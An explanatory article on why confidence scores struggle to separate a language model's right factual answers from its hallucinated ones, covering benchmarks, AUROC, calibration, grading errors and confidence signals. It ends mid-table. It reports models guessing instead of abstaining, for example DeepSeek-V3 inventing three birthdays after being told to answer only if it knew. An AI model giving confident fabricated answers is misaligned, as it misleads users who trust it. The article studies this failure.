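# Why it is hard to tell a language model's right factual answers from its wrong ones

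## What it means to tell right answers from wrong ones

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to generate text. Training stores many facts in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Factual recall is the task of answering a short factual question from these stored facts, without a search engine or any supplied document. Some answers are wrong, and these, which researchers often call hallucinations, tend to read just as smoothly as the right ones. Many methods therefore score each answer, aiming to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. On factual recall, these scores usually do better than chance, but they seldom come close to a perfect ranking.

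### How a model answers from memory

A user might ask a language model, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of looking it up in a table. Software first splits the question into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, perhaps the first piece of "Michio", and adds it to the text. These last two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

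The model computes these probabilities from the question in many layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. A score can use hidden states, token probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, or the model's own statement of how sure it is.

This procedure does not guarantee a true answer. Even if the model learned little about the 2010 award in training, some continuation will still be the most probable, and it may be the name of another prominent researcher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. It would have been better for the model to abstain, for example by saying "I don't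 know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Question sets and grading

To study these scores, researchers need questions with known answers and a rule for deciding which responses are right. Much of the evidence comes from a few public question sets.

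Two of the older sets use questions that people wrote for their own purposes. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. NQ-open contains queries that people typed into Google. Lee, Chang and Toutanova created it in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) by taking an earlier dataset, keeping only the questions with answers of five tokens or fewer, and discarding the accompanying documents. Its test portion has 3,610 questions. The standard grading method for both sets is string matching, which counts a response as right if it is identical to an accepted answer after small adjustments such as lowercasing. For TriviaQA, the accepted answers include alternative names from Wikipedia.

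EntityQuestions and PopQA take their facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021) by writing templates for 24 common relations, so that a birthplace entry becomes "Where was Arve Furset born?" PopQA, from Mallen, Asai and colleagues' *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. It also records monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, which makes it useful for studying long-tail facts (those about subjects that training text rarely mentions). Its grading is looser, counting a response as right if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it.

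SimpleQA, the source of the Rosenblatt question, is harder by design. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong and two people had independently reached the same answer. The set has 4,326 questions. A language model grades each response against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged response that still gives a wrong name counts as incorrect.

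Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA question set down to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded), checked sources that disagreed, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. Every grading rule still makes some mistakes. String matching, for example, rejects right answers whose wording is not on the list of accepted answers.

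### Ranking answers with AUROC

Discrimination is how well a score ranks a model's right answers above its wrong ones. Its standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers score at least that high. The area under it has a simpler interpretation, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes as

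AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and C⁻ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one. In words, AUROC is the chance that the right answer scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve.

The calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose a model has answered six questions, with these invented scores:

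| Answer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 |
| B | wrong | 0.90 |
| C | right | 0.80 |
| D | right | 0.60 |
| E | wrong | 0.60 |
| F | wrong | 0.20 |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. A outranks all three wrong answers, for 3 points. C outranks E and F but not B, for 2 points. D outranks F, ties with E and ranks below B, for 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is about 0.72. Answer B accounts for 2 of the 2.5 lost points. Without it, the AUROC would be 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92.

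An AUROC of 0.95 means that in about one in twenty pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer scores higher. It does not measure how many of the model's answers are right. The two answers in a pair usually belong to different questions, so a score that only tracked how easy each question is could reach a respectable AUROC without containing any information about the particular answer.

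### Why calibration is a different matter

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

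ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree, so the ECE is zero and a user would know how often the model errs. But right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores would not help the user decide which answers to doubt.

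A model's confidence values can also separate right answers from wrong ones and still be inaccurate. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. A model that gave 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, despite being far too confident in its wrong answers. This fault is comparatively easy to repair. Guo and colleagues describe several ways to use a set of graded answers to convert the old confidence values into more accurate ones. But a conversion that preserves the order of the scores cannot help where a wrong answer scored higher than a right one.

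Measurements on real models also show the two properties changing by different amounts. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training in reporting its confidence. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell by four-fifths, from 0.41 to 0.08. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83, which removed only about a third of the misordered pairs.

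Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats discrimination as less useful in deployment, because users need confidence values they can take at face value. Yona and colleagues favor discrimination, because nobody can remove wrong answers without knowing which ones they are. Theirs is the better case for the task of separating right answers from wrong ones, though calibration still helps when someone must choose a confidence threshold.

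### What an AUROC of 0.95 buys

A system often sets a threshold on a score, gives the answers that score above it, and abstains on the rest. This works less well the more the scores of right and wrong answers overlap.

If the scores of right answers and wrong answers each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread but different averages, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d of about 2.33, and an AUROC of 0.80 to about 1.19. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the average score of right answers lets 90% of right answers pass. The share of wrong answers that also pass is 1 − Φ(d − 1.28).

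| AUROC | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy of kept answers if half of all answers are right | Accuracy of kept answers if 10% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15% | 86% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 63% | 16% |

The last column reflects how many of the answers are wrong to begin with. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.95, the threshold keeps 90 of the right answers, but it also keeps about 15% of the wrong ones, or about 133. Starting with only 10% right is plausible for hard questions. When Haas and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, it was right on 12% of the SimpleQA Verified questions that it attempted.

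Real scores don't fit two equal bell curves exactly. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, analyzed the token probabilities of three small open models and found that the scores of right answers were more spread out than those of wrong answers under every condition. Suppose the wrong answers have 0.6 times the spread of the right ones, which is within the range of Cacioli's estimates. At an AUROC of 0.95, the share of wrong answers that pass is 14%, barely different from the share with equal spreads. At 0.80, it rises from 54% with equal spreads to 69%. Two scores with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at a given threshold, so Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full trade-off curve.

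Yona and colleagues examined the same trade-off by starting with a target for errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of its answers right, then raised the threshold until it answered only 5% of all questions wrongly. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss was about 28% at 0.85, and they put it below 5% only at 0.95 and above. The equal bell curves used earlier give a loss of about 7% at 0.95, so the exact figure depends on the shape of the distributions. Because the 5% target also counts questions on which the model abstains, the error rate among the answers it still gives is higher, about 12% at an AUROC of 0.71.

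0.95 is a practical benchmark because, around that level, filtering out most errors no longer means discarding many right answers, at least for a model that is usually right. The number is a convenient marker with no special mathematical status.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right is then worth giving only if c − p(1 − c) is positive, so c must exceed p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. Applying this rule requires calibrated confidence, and the number of right answers withheld depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

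How often a model abstains is a poor guide to either property. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%, yet each was right on about 54% of its attempts. These figures depend on both what a model knows and how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC comes closer to isolating that separation, but it doesn't show where the ranking fails. An AUROC below 1 might come from many pairs with middling scores or, as in the six-answer example, from a few wrong answers that score as high as the best right ones. A better threshold can do little about those high-scoring wrong answers. The question is therefore which right-wrong pairs a score puts in the wrong order, and why.

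## The measured scores and how far to trust them

On recent tests of factual recall, most AUROC values fall between about 0.6 and 0.86. A few exceed 0.95, but they come from a single study with fewer than ten wrong answers per model. Some other high scores measure something besides whether a recalled answer is right, or depend on clues in the test's wording. Even on a sound test, the highest achievable score is below 1 because graders make mistakes.

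### Recent results on factual recall

Researchers have tested several signals of whether an answer is correct. Some scores use the token probabilities of the answer, and others use verbalized confidence, the model's own statement of how sure it is. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is asked whether its own answer is right. Sampling agreement is how often the model's repeated answers to a question have the same meaning. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden states.

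Most of the figures below come from three papers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared signals that need only the model's text output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested verbalized confidence and probes on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (the source of NQ-open). *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured token probabilities in four small open models. The table also includes the GPT-4.1-mini result from the previous section.

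| Signal | Model | Questions | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | DeepSeek Flash; Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.956; 0.937 | Meyer and colleagues |
| P(True) | DeepSeek Flash; Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.920; 0.959 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Sampling agreement | DeepSeek Flash; Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.765; 0.790 | Meyer and colleagues |
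| Average of verbalized confidence and sampling agreement | DeepSeek Flash; Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.973; 0.926 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Verbalized confidence | GPT-4.1-mini, before and after extra training | TriviaQA | 0.75; 0.83 | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Verbalized confidence | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | 0.61; 0.70 | Kale |
| Verbalized confidence | Five open models | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | 0.60 to 0.71 | Kale |
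| Probe | Five open models, average | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | 0.76 | Kale |
| Token probability | Four open models | 5,000 from TriviaQA | 0.75 to 0.86 | Cacioli |

These rows are hard to compare. Verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.937 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 but 0.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer model may be better at judging its answers, but the tests also differ. Meyer and colleagues used fairly easy questions (both of their models got more than 90% right) and corrected some of the grading by hand. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the sample, included PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and graded by exact match. Any of these choices could change the AUROC.

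Comparisons within one study are safer. In Kale's experiments, the best probes beat verbalized confidence by about 0.10 on the same questions and open models.

### The results above 0.95

All three values above 0.95 in the table come from Meyer and colleagues. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 questions from TriviaQA, and each model returned a short answer and a confidence. They asked for P(True) as a number in a separate request, and made three more requests for fresh answers to measure agreement. They then dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. That left DeepSeek Flash with 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 with 91 and 8.

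The AUROC of 0.956 is an average over 810 pairs, each combining one of the 90 right answers with one of the 9 wrong ones. Because the pairs reuse the same nine wrong answers, they provide less evidence than 810 independent pairs would. A tenth wrong answer that outranked half of the right ones would lower the score to 0.91.

Meyer and colleagues give intervals for the differences between signals but not for each AUROC. If the scores follow the equal bell curves from the previous section, the AUROC of 0.956 has a standard error of about 0.03 and a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.99, calculated on the log-odds scale to keep it below 1. A test of 1,000 questions at the same accuracy would produce about 90 wrong answers and cut the standard error to about 0.01.

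The 0.973 comes from averaging verbalized confidence with sampling agreement. This raised DeepSeek's AUROC by 0.017, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.029 to 0.086, so the gain may be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.926.

Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC of 0.959 for P(True) depends on how the researchers phrased the question. They kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again, first with a paraphrased question and then by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The AUROC fell to 0.927 and 0.909. Across both models, rewording the question moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers from one side of 0.8 to the other.

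Sampling agreement did much worse than the other signals, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three fresh answers matched the original wrong one. These errors received the highest possible agreement score, so no right answer could score higher.

The study is good evidence that some recent models can rank their answers to easy trivia questions well. However, the models gave too few wrong answers to establish that any of these signals scores above 0.95.

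### How grading errors limit the score

Meyer and colleagues also checked the answers that string matching had marked wrong, which were 14 of DeepSeek's 100 and 12 of Sonnet's. They found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right. In one case, the matching had rejected a fuller or shorter form of the name "James Hazell". In another, the answer key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers did not check the answers marked right, so the number of wrong answers among them is unknown.

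Mistakes like these put a ceiling on AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. Now imagine a perfect detector, which scores every truly right answer above every truly wrong one. Draw one answer marked right and one marked wrong at random. There are four possibilities:

- Both grades are correct, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The detector ranks the pair as the grades require and earns 1 point.
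- Both answers are really right, with probability (1 − a)b. The detector has no reason to prefer either, so it earns half a point on average.
- Both answers are really wrong, with probability a(1 − b). Again it earns half a point on average.
- Both grades are incorrect, with probability ab. The detector ranks the two answers correctly, which is the opposite of what the grades require, and earns nothing.

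Adding these up gives

highest expected AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ½(1 − a)b + ½a(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b)/2

The same reasoning applies to an imperfect detector. Its measured AUROC is 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b), so grading errors shrink its margin over chance to 1 − a − b times the true margin.

A few faulty grades can matter a lot when a model is usually right. Suppose faulty answer keys cause right answers to be marked wrong on 2% of all questions, and no wrong answers are marked right. If measured accuracy is 60%, then 40% of answers are marked wrong, and b is 2/40, or 5%. If measured accuracy is 91%, only 9% are marked wrong, and b is 2/9, or 22%.

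| Measured accuracy | Share of "wrong" answers that are really right | Ceiling for a perfect detector | Measured AUROC of a detector whose true AUROC is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 91% | 22% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Easy question sets can raise AUROC because they may contain fewer of the obscure facts that models have trouble judging. They can also lower it, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are grading mistakes. Randomly discarding right answers to balance the sample does not fix this second problem, since the share of misgraded answers among those marked wrong stays the same.

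On a very hard test, marking a wrong answer right distorts the score more than marking a right answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has 12% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. If wrong answers were marked right on just 1% of the questions it attempted, they would make up one in twelve of the answers marked right, and the ceiling on the measured score would be about 0.96.

Meyer and colleagues found higher grading error rates on TriviaQA than the 2% in the example. Four of the 14 DeepSeek answers marked wrong were right, so even a perfect detector would be expected to score an AUROC of about 0.86 on the uncorrected grades. For Claude Sonnet 5, that ceiling is about 0.88. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.956 would be expected to score about 0.83 on DeepSeek's uncorrected grades. The error rates come from 100 questions and one matching rule, so they may not hold for TriviaQA as a whole.

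Language models also make mistakes as graders. In a second experiment, Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 claims from short biographies against Wikipedia articles. It labeled 20 claims as contradicted by the article. When the researchers read these 20, they changed 15 labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". A test that relied on the original labels would have counted those 15 claims as errors. However, 20 claims are a small sample, and checking a claim against a long article is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference.

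The ceiling formula assumes that misgraded right answers get scores similar to those of other right answers, and likewise for wrong answers. But right answers with unusual wording might receive lower confidence, so marking them wrong would lower the measured score less than the formula predicts. A probe trained on faulty grades can also learn the grader's biases, such as a tendency to reject long answers, and score above the ceiling without being any better at detecting false statements.

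However, grading errors cannot explain most of the gap between typical results and 0.95. The error rates a and b would have to add up to about 42% for a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 to score the 0.76 measured in Kale's experiments. That would be a very high rate, even for exact matching, which is strict enough to cause many mistakes. If a and b added up to 5%, correcting the grades would raise the AUROC only from 0.76 to about 0.77.

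### SpanUQ predicts disagreement and not correctness

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to find the individual claims in a longer text and score each one. SpanUQ's AUROC on biographies by the open model Qwen3-14B was 0.953 for the best-known people and still 0.937 for the least-known.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts whether the model's other responses contradict a claim, not whether the claim is true. To make the labels, Zhang and colleagues had the model write one main response and 20 further responses to the same prompt. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each further response supported a given claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the responses that took a position, and a claim counts as a hallucination if this share is at least one half. Nobody consulted an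 outside source at this stage, and the researchers state that the label does not measure factuality.

An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that the probe is good at predicting whether the model would contradict itself. This is useful because one quick calculation replaces 20 extra responses. But if the model makes the same false claim every time, the claim is labeled as having no uncertainty, and the probe's AUROC goes up when it scores the claim as safe.

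Zhang and colleagues also measured how often this happens. Five people checked 2,000 claims from several kinds of text against outside sources and found 18.6% of them false. Of the claims that most responses had supported, 8.6% were false. There were so many of these claims that they account for about 147 of the 373 false ones, nearly two in five.

The paper's counts can also be used to estimate how well the label itself would detect false claims. The paper sorts the claims into five bands by the share of contradictions and gives the percentage of false claims in each. If claims in the same band are treated as ties, the label has an AUROC of about 0.85 against the human judgments. The exact value could be somewhat higher, since the bands hide smaller differences, but 0.85 is a better guide than 0.95 to how well self-contradiction separates false claims from true ones.

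The probe's results against the human judgments are consistent with this. Removing the 20% of claims that it scored as most uncertain lowered the share of false claims from 18.6% to 10.5%, which means it caught about 55% of the false claims. A perfect detector would have caught all of them, since they made up less than 20% of the total.

### Tests that give the answer away

A detector can also score well by exploiting how a test was built. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for this problem in six collections of questions and responses. They compared 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and ran a smaller selection on 11 other open models.

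Four of the six collections supply both right and wrong answers instead of using answers that the tested model generates. ChatGPT wrote the answers in HaluEval. When a model is asked to write wrong answers, they can differ from right ones in style and vocabulary, and a detector may learn to recognize those differences.

To test how well wording alone separates right answers from wrong ones, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that measures only word overlap between the texts, giving more weight to rarer words. It has no access to the model that the other methods examine. On HaluEval it reached an AUROC of 0.98. Two of the methods that read hidden states reached 1.00, a small improvement over word overlap alone.

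DRIFT, one of the paper's own methods, is a probe that uses changes in hidden states between layers. On HaluEval, its AUROC dropped from 0.96 with the ready-made answers to 0.62 when the model answered the questions freely.

The two remaining collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, gave very different results. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B and averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. The paper treats this as a genuine signal because it classifies HaluBench as free of ready-made answers. However, its results table lists 0.77 for the word-overlap baseline on HaluBench, while another passage describes that baseline as at chance. If 0.77 is correct, wording may also account for part of the probes' success.

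Two HaluBench results have an AUROC above 0.95, and the paper marks both as validated. One method, which compares hidden states just before and just after the answer, scored 0.966. A combination of four methods, including that one, scored 0.956. But the paper says elsewhere that the 0.966 method requires ready-made answers, which HaluBench is not supposed to have. It leaves out both results when it names 0.91 as the best score free of such problems, so 0.91 is the safer figure.

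Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is close to chance, but their full table includes two exceptions, 0.39 and 0.78, that they do not explain. In RAGTruth, the model receives passages of text and human experts judge whether its response is faithful to them, so the benchmark does not test recall. A response can be true but unsupported by the passage, or can faithfully repeat a mistake in it. Low scores on RAGTruth are therefore little evidence of how well a detector would handle answers from memory.

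TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is closer to factual recall. The highest score on it that the authors accept as free of wording clues was SAPLMA's 0.75 on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA averaged 0.71 across the 12 models. The word-overlap baseline reached 0.69, and the authors treat a lead of less than 0.05 over it as a warning sign. DRIFT scored 0.73, so its lead is too small to pass.

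*PARALLAX* is thus more useful for understanding faulty tests than for estimating the AUROC to expect on recall. It mainly shows that a detector's high score needs to be compared with the score of a baseline that has no access to the model. If the baseline also scores high, the test is too easy to show what the detector has learned.

### When M-ratio and AUROC disagree

Even with a sound test, researchers can reach different conclusions about which model judges its answers best. Cacioli compared AUROC with M-ratio, a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise and how well they judge their own decisions.

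Cacioli calculated M-ratio from token probabilities. The method first splits a model's answers at the middle of their token probabilities, treating the upper half as predictions of "right" and the lower half as predictions of "wrong". A quantity called d′ describes how well this split separates right answers from wrong ones. A second quantity, meta-d′, describes how well the finer differences within each half indicate whether the prediction was correct. It is on the same scale as d′, so the two can form a ratio:

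M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means the finer differences are as informative as the theory predicts from the split, and a lower value means they are less informative than that.

On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, Mistral 7B had the highest AUROC of the four models, 0.861, but the lowest M-ratio, 0.85. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest AUROC, 0.752, and tied for the highest M-ratio, 1.05. The two Llama models keep the same order under both measures, so Cacioli's description of the rankings as fully inverted is slightly too strong. The 95% intervals for Mistral's and Gemma's M-ratios also overlap slightly.

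The disagreement is possible because M-ratio divides out how well the token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. That may help a researcher who wants to know whether a model's confidence is as informative as it could be, but someone deciding which answers to doubt needs scores that separate them well. Mistral's scores are better by that standard.

### Whether recall is harder than reasoning

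Researchers often expect right and wrong answers to be harder to tell apart when a model recalls a fact than when it reasons. The usual explanation is that the model can redo a calculation another way. After multiplying 17 by 24, for example, it can work out 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, get 408, and compare that with its first result. It can't usually work out a birth date from other facts. If it has stored the wrong date, a second attempt will probably retrieve the same one. The model might know a related fact that exposes the mistake, such as the person's age at a dated event, but for obscure people it often won't.

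The largest comparison supports this expectation. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They measured confidence by token probability, by the number a model stated, and by hedging words such as "probably", which another language model converted into a score. Confidence was more reliable in subjects they class as reasoning, such as math and biology, than in knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and history.

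This is indirect evidence about recall, though, because models in this test choose from a list of answers instead of producing one from memory. A question's subject is also a rough guide to whether it tests recall or reasoning, since many law questions require reasoning and many biology questions require facts.

Kale's experiments separate the tasks more clearly, and their results are mixed. Every row of the table except the last gives the AUROC of verbalized confidence after the model has answered.

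| Model | Factual recall | Logic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Probes, average of the five open models | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have much lower scores on recall than on math, as the usual explanation predicts. Four of the five open models have higher scores on recall than on math, and Mistral Nemo's two scores are practically equal. Probes also do best on recall. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, typically around 0.05. The logic scores are also harder to interpret because some of those questions have only two possible answers. A model can often be right by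 luck on these, and no confidence score can be expected to pick out lucky guesses.

Redoing a calculation may help only models that are good at calculating, which would reconcile these results. A weak model may repeat its mistake or make a new one. Kale also asked each model for its confidence before it answered, which partly tests this idea. In math, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.50 before answering, no better than chance, to 0.79 afterward. In recall, it rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. Working through the problem seems to have helped the model judge whether it was right much more in math than in recall. But GPT-5.4, the other of the two strongest models, did not show this pattern, gaining about as much in recall (0.04) as in math (0.03).

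Long reasoning does not guarantee a high AUROC either. It gives a detector more to examine, but a wrong argument can be as convincing as a wrong name. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected about 347,000 responses from six open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions covered math, finance, medicine, law and general knowledge. The best detector, a separate language model that read the whole response, averaged 0.672, and verbalized confidence averaged 0.603. These scores are no higher than many of the scores for recall, though this test was harder than most in the recall table because the detectors that needed training had learned from different question sets.

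## Confidence read from the model's answers

Many confidence scores use only the text of a model's answers and the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. The four best-known signals of this kind are token probability, verbalized confidence, P(True) and sampling agreement. They differ in how much computation they need and in how well they work on a given model. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer can score as high as a right one on all four.

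### Token probability

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i, given the question and the tokens before it. If "Michio Sugeno" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98, the answer has a probability of about 0.44. Long answers multiply more numbers below 1 and so tend to score lower. Some methods correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

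Token probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates it when writing an answer, but some companies don't let users see it. Its main flaw is that it measures how likely the model was to choose a particular wording, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. A model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital, Paris", so each wording gets a lower probability than the fact they share, and a wrong answer with one obvious wording can score higher than any of them.

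Short factual answers usually have one standard form, which limits this problem. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested several signals on 914 SimpleQA questions. Token probability had the highest AUROC of any method they tried, at 0.800 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues studied several ways of asking in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), including a prompt that asks for several guesses and a probability for each. Other prompts offer a scale of phrases. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and lists ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to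 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes one short extra request, or a few extra words in the original response, and works with any model that produces text. However, many models state nearly the same high number for every answer, and the resulting ties between right and wrong answers pull the AUROC toward 0.5.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model sees the question and its own answer, and a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. Instead of reading the reply, the researcher takes the probabilities of the two possible replies:

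P(True) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Measuring P(True) requires one more run of the model and access to its token probabilities. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can separate two answers that would both get "99%" in words. In practice, its values can still cluster near 1. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the open model Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, so many answers had a P(True) close to 1 that every useful threshold accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

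### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement uses this variation. The simplest version is to ask the question several times and count how many of the new answers match the original.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculated it in three steps:

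1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialized model decides.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. The standard version weights each answer by its token probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers works about as well. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning.

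The following answers are invented to show what the measure detects.

| Question | Right answer | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno | Geoffrey Hinton (3), John Hopfield (2), Teuvo Kohonen (2), Yann LeCun (1), Bernard Widrow (1), Michio Sugeno (1) | 1.70 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney (10) | 0 |

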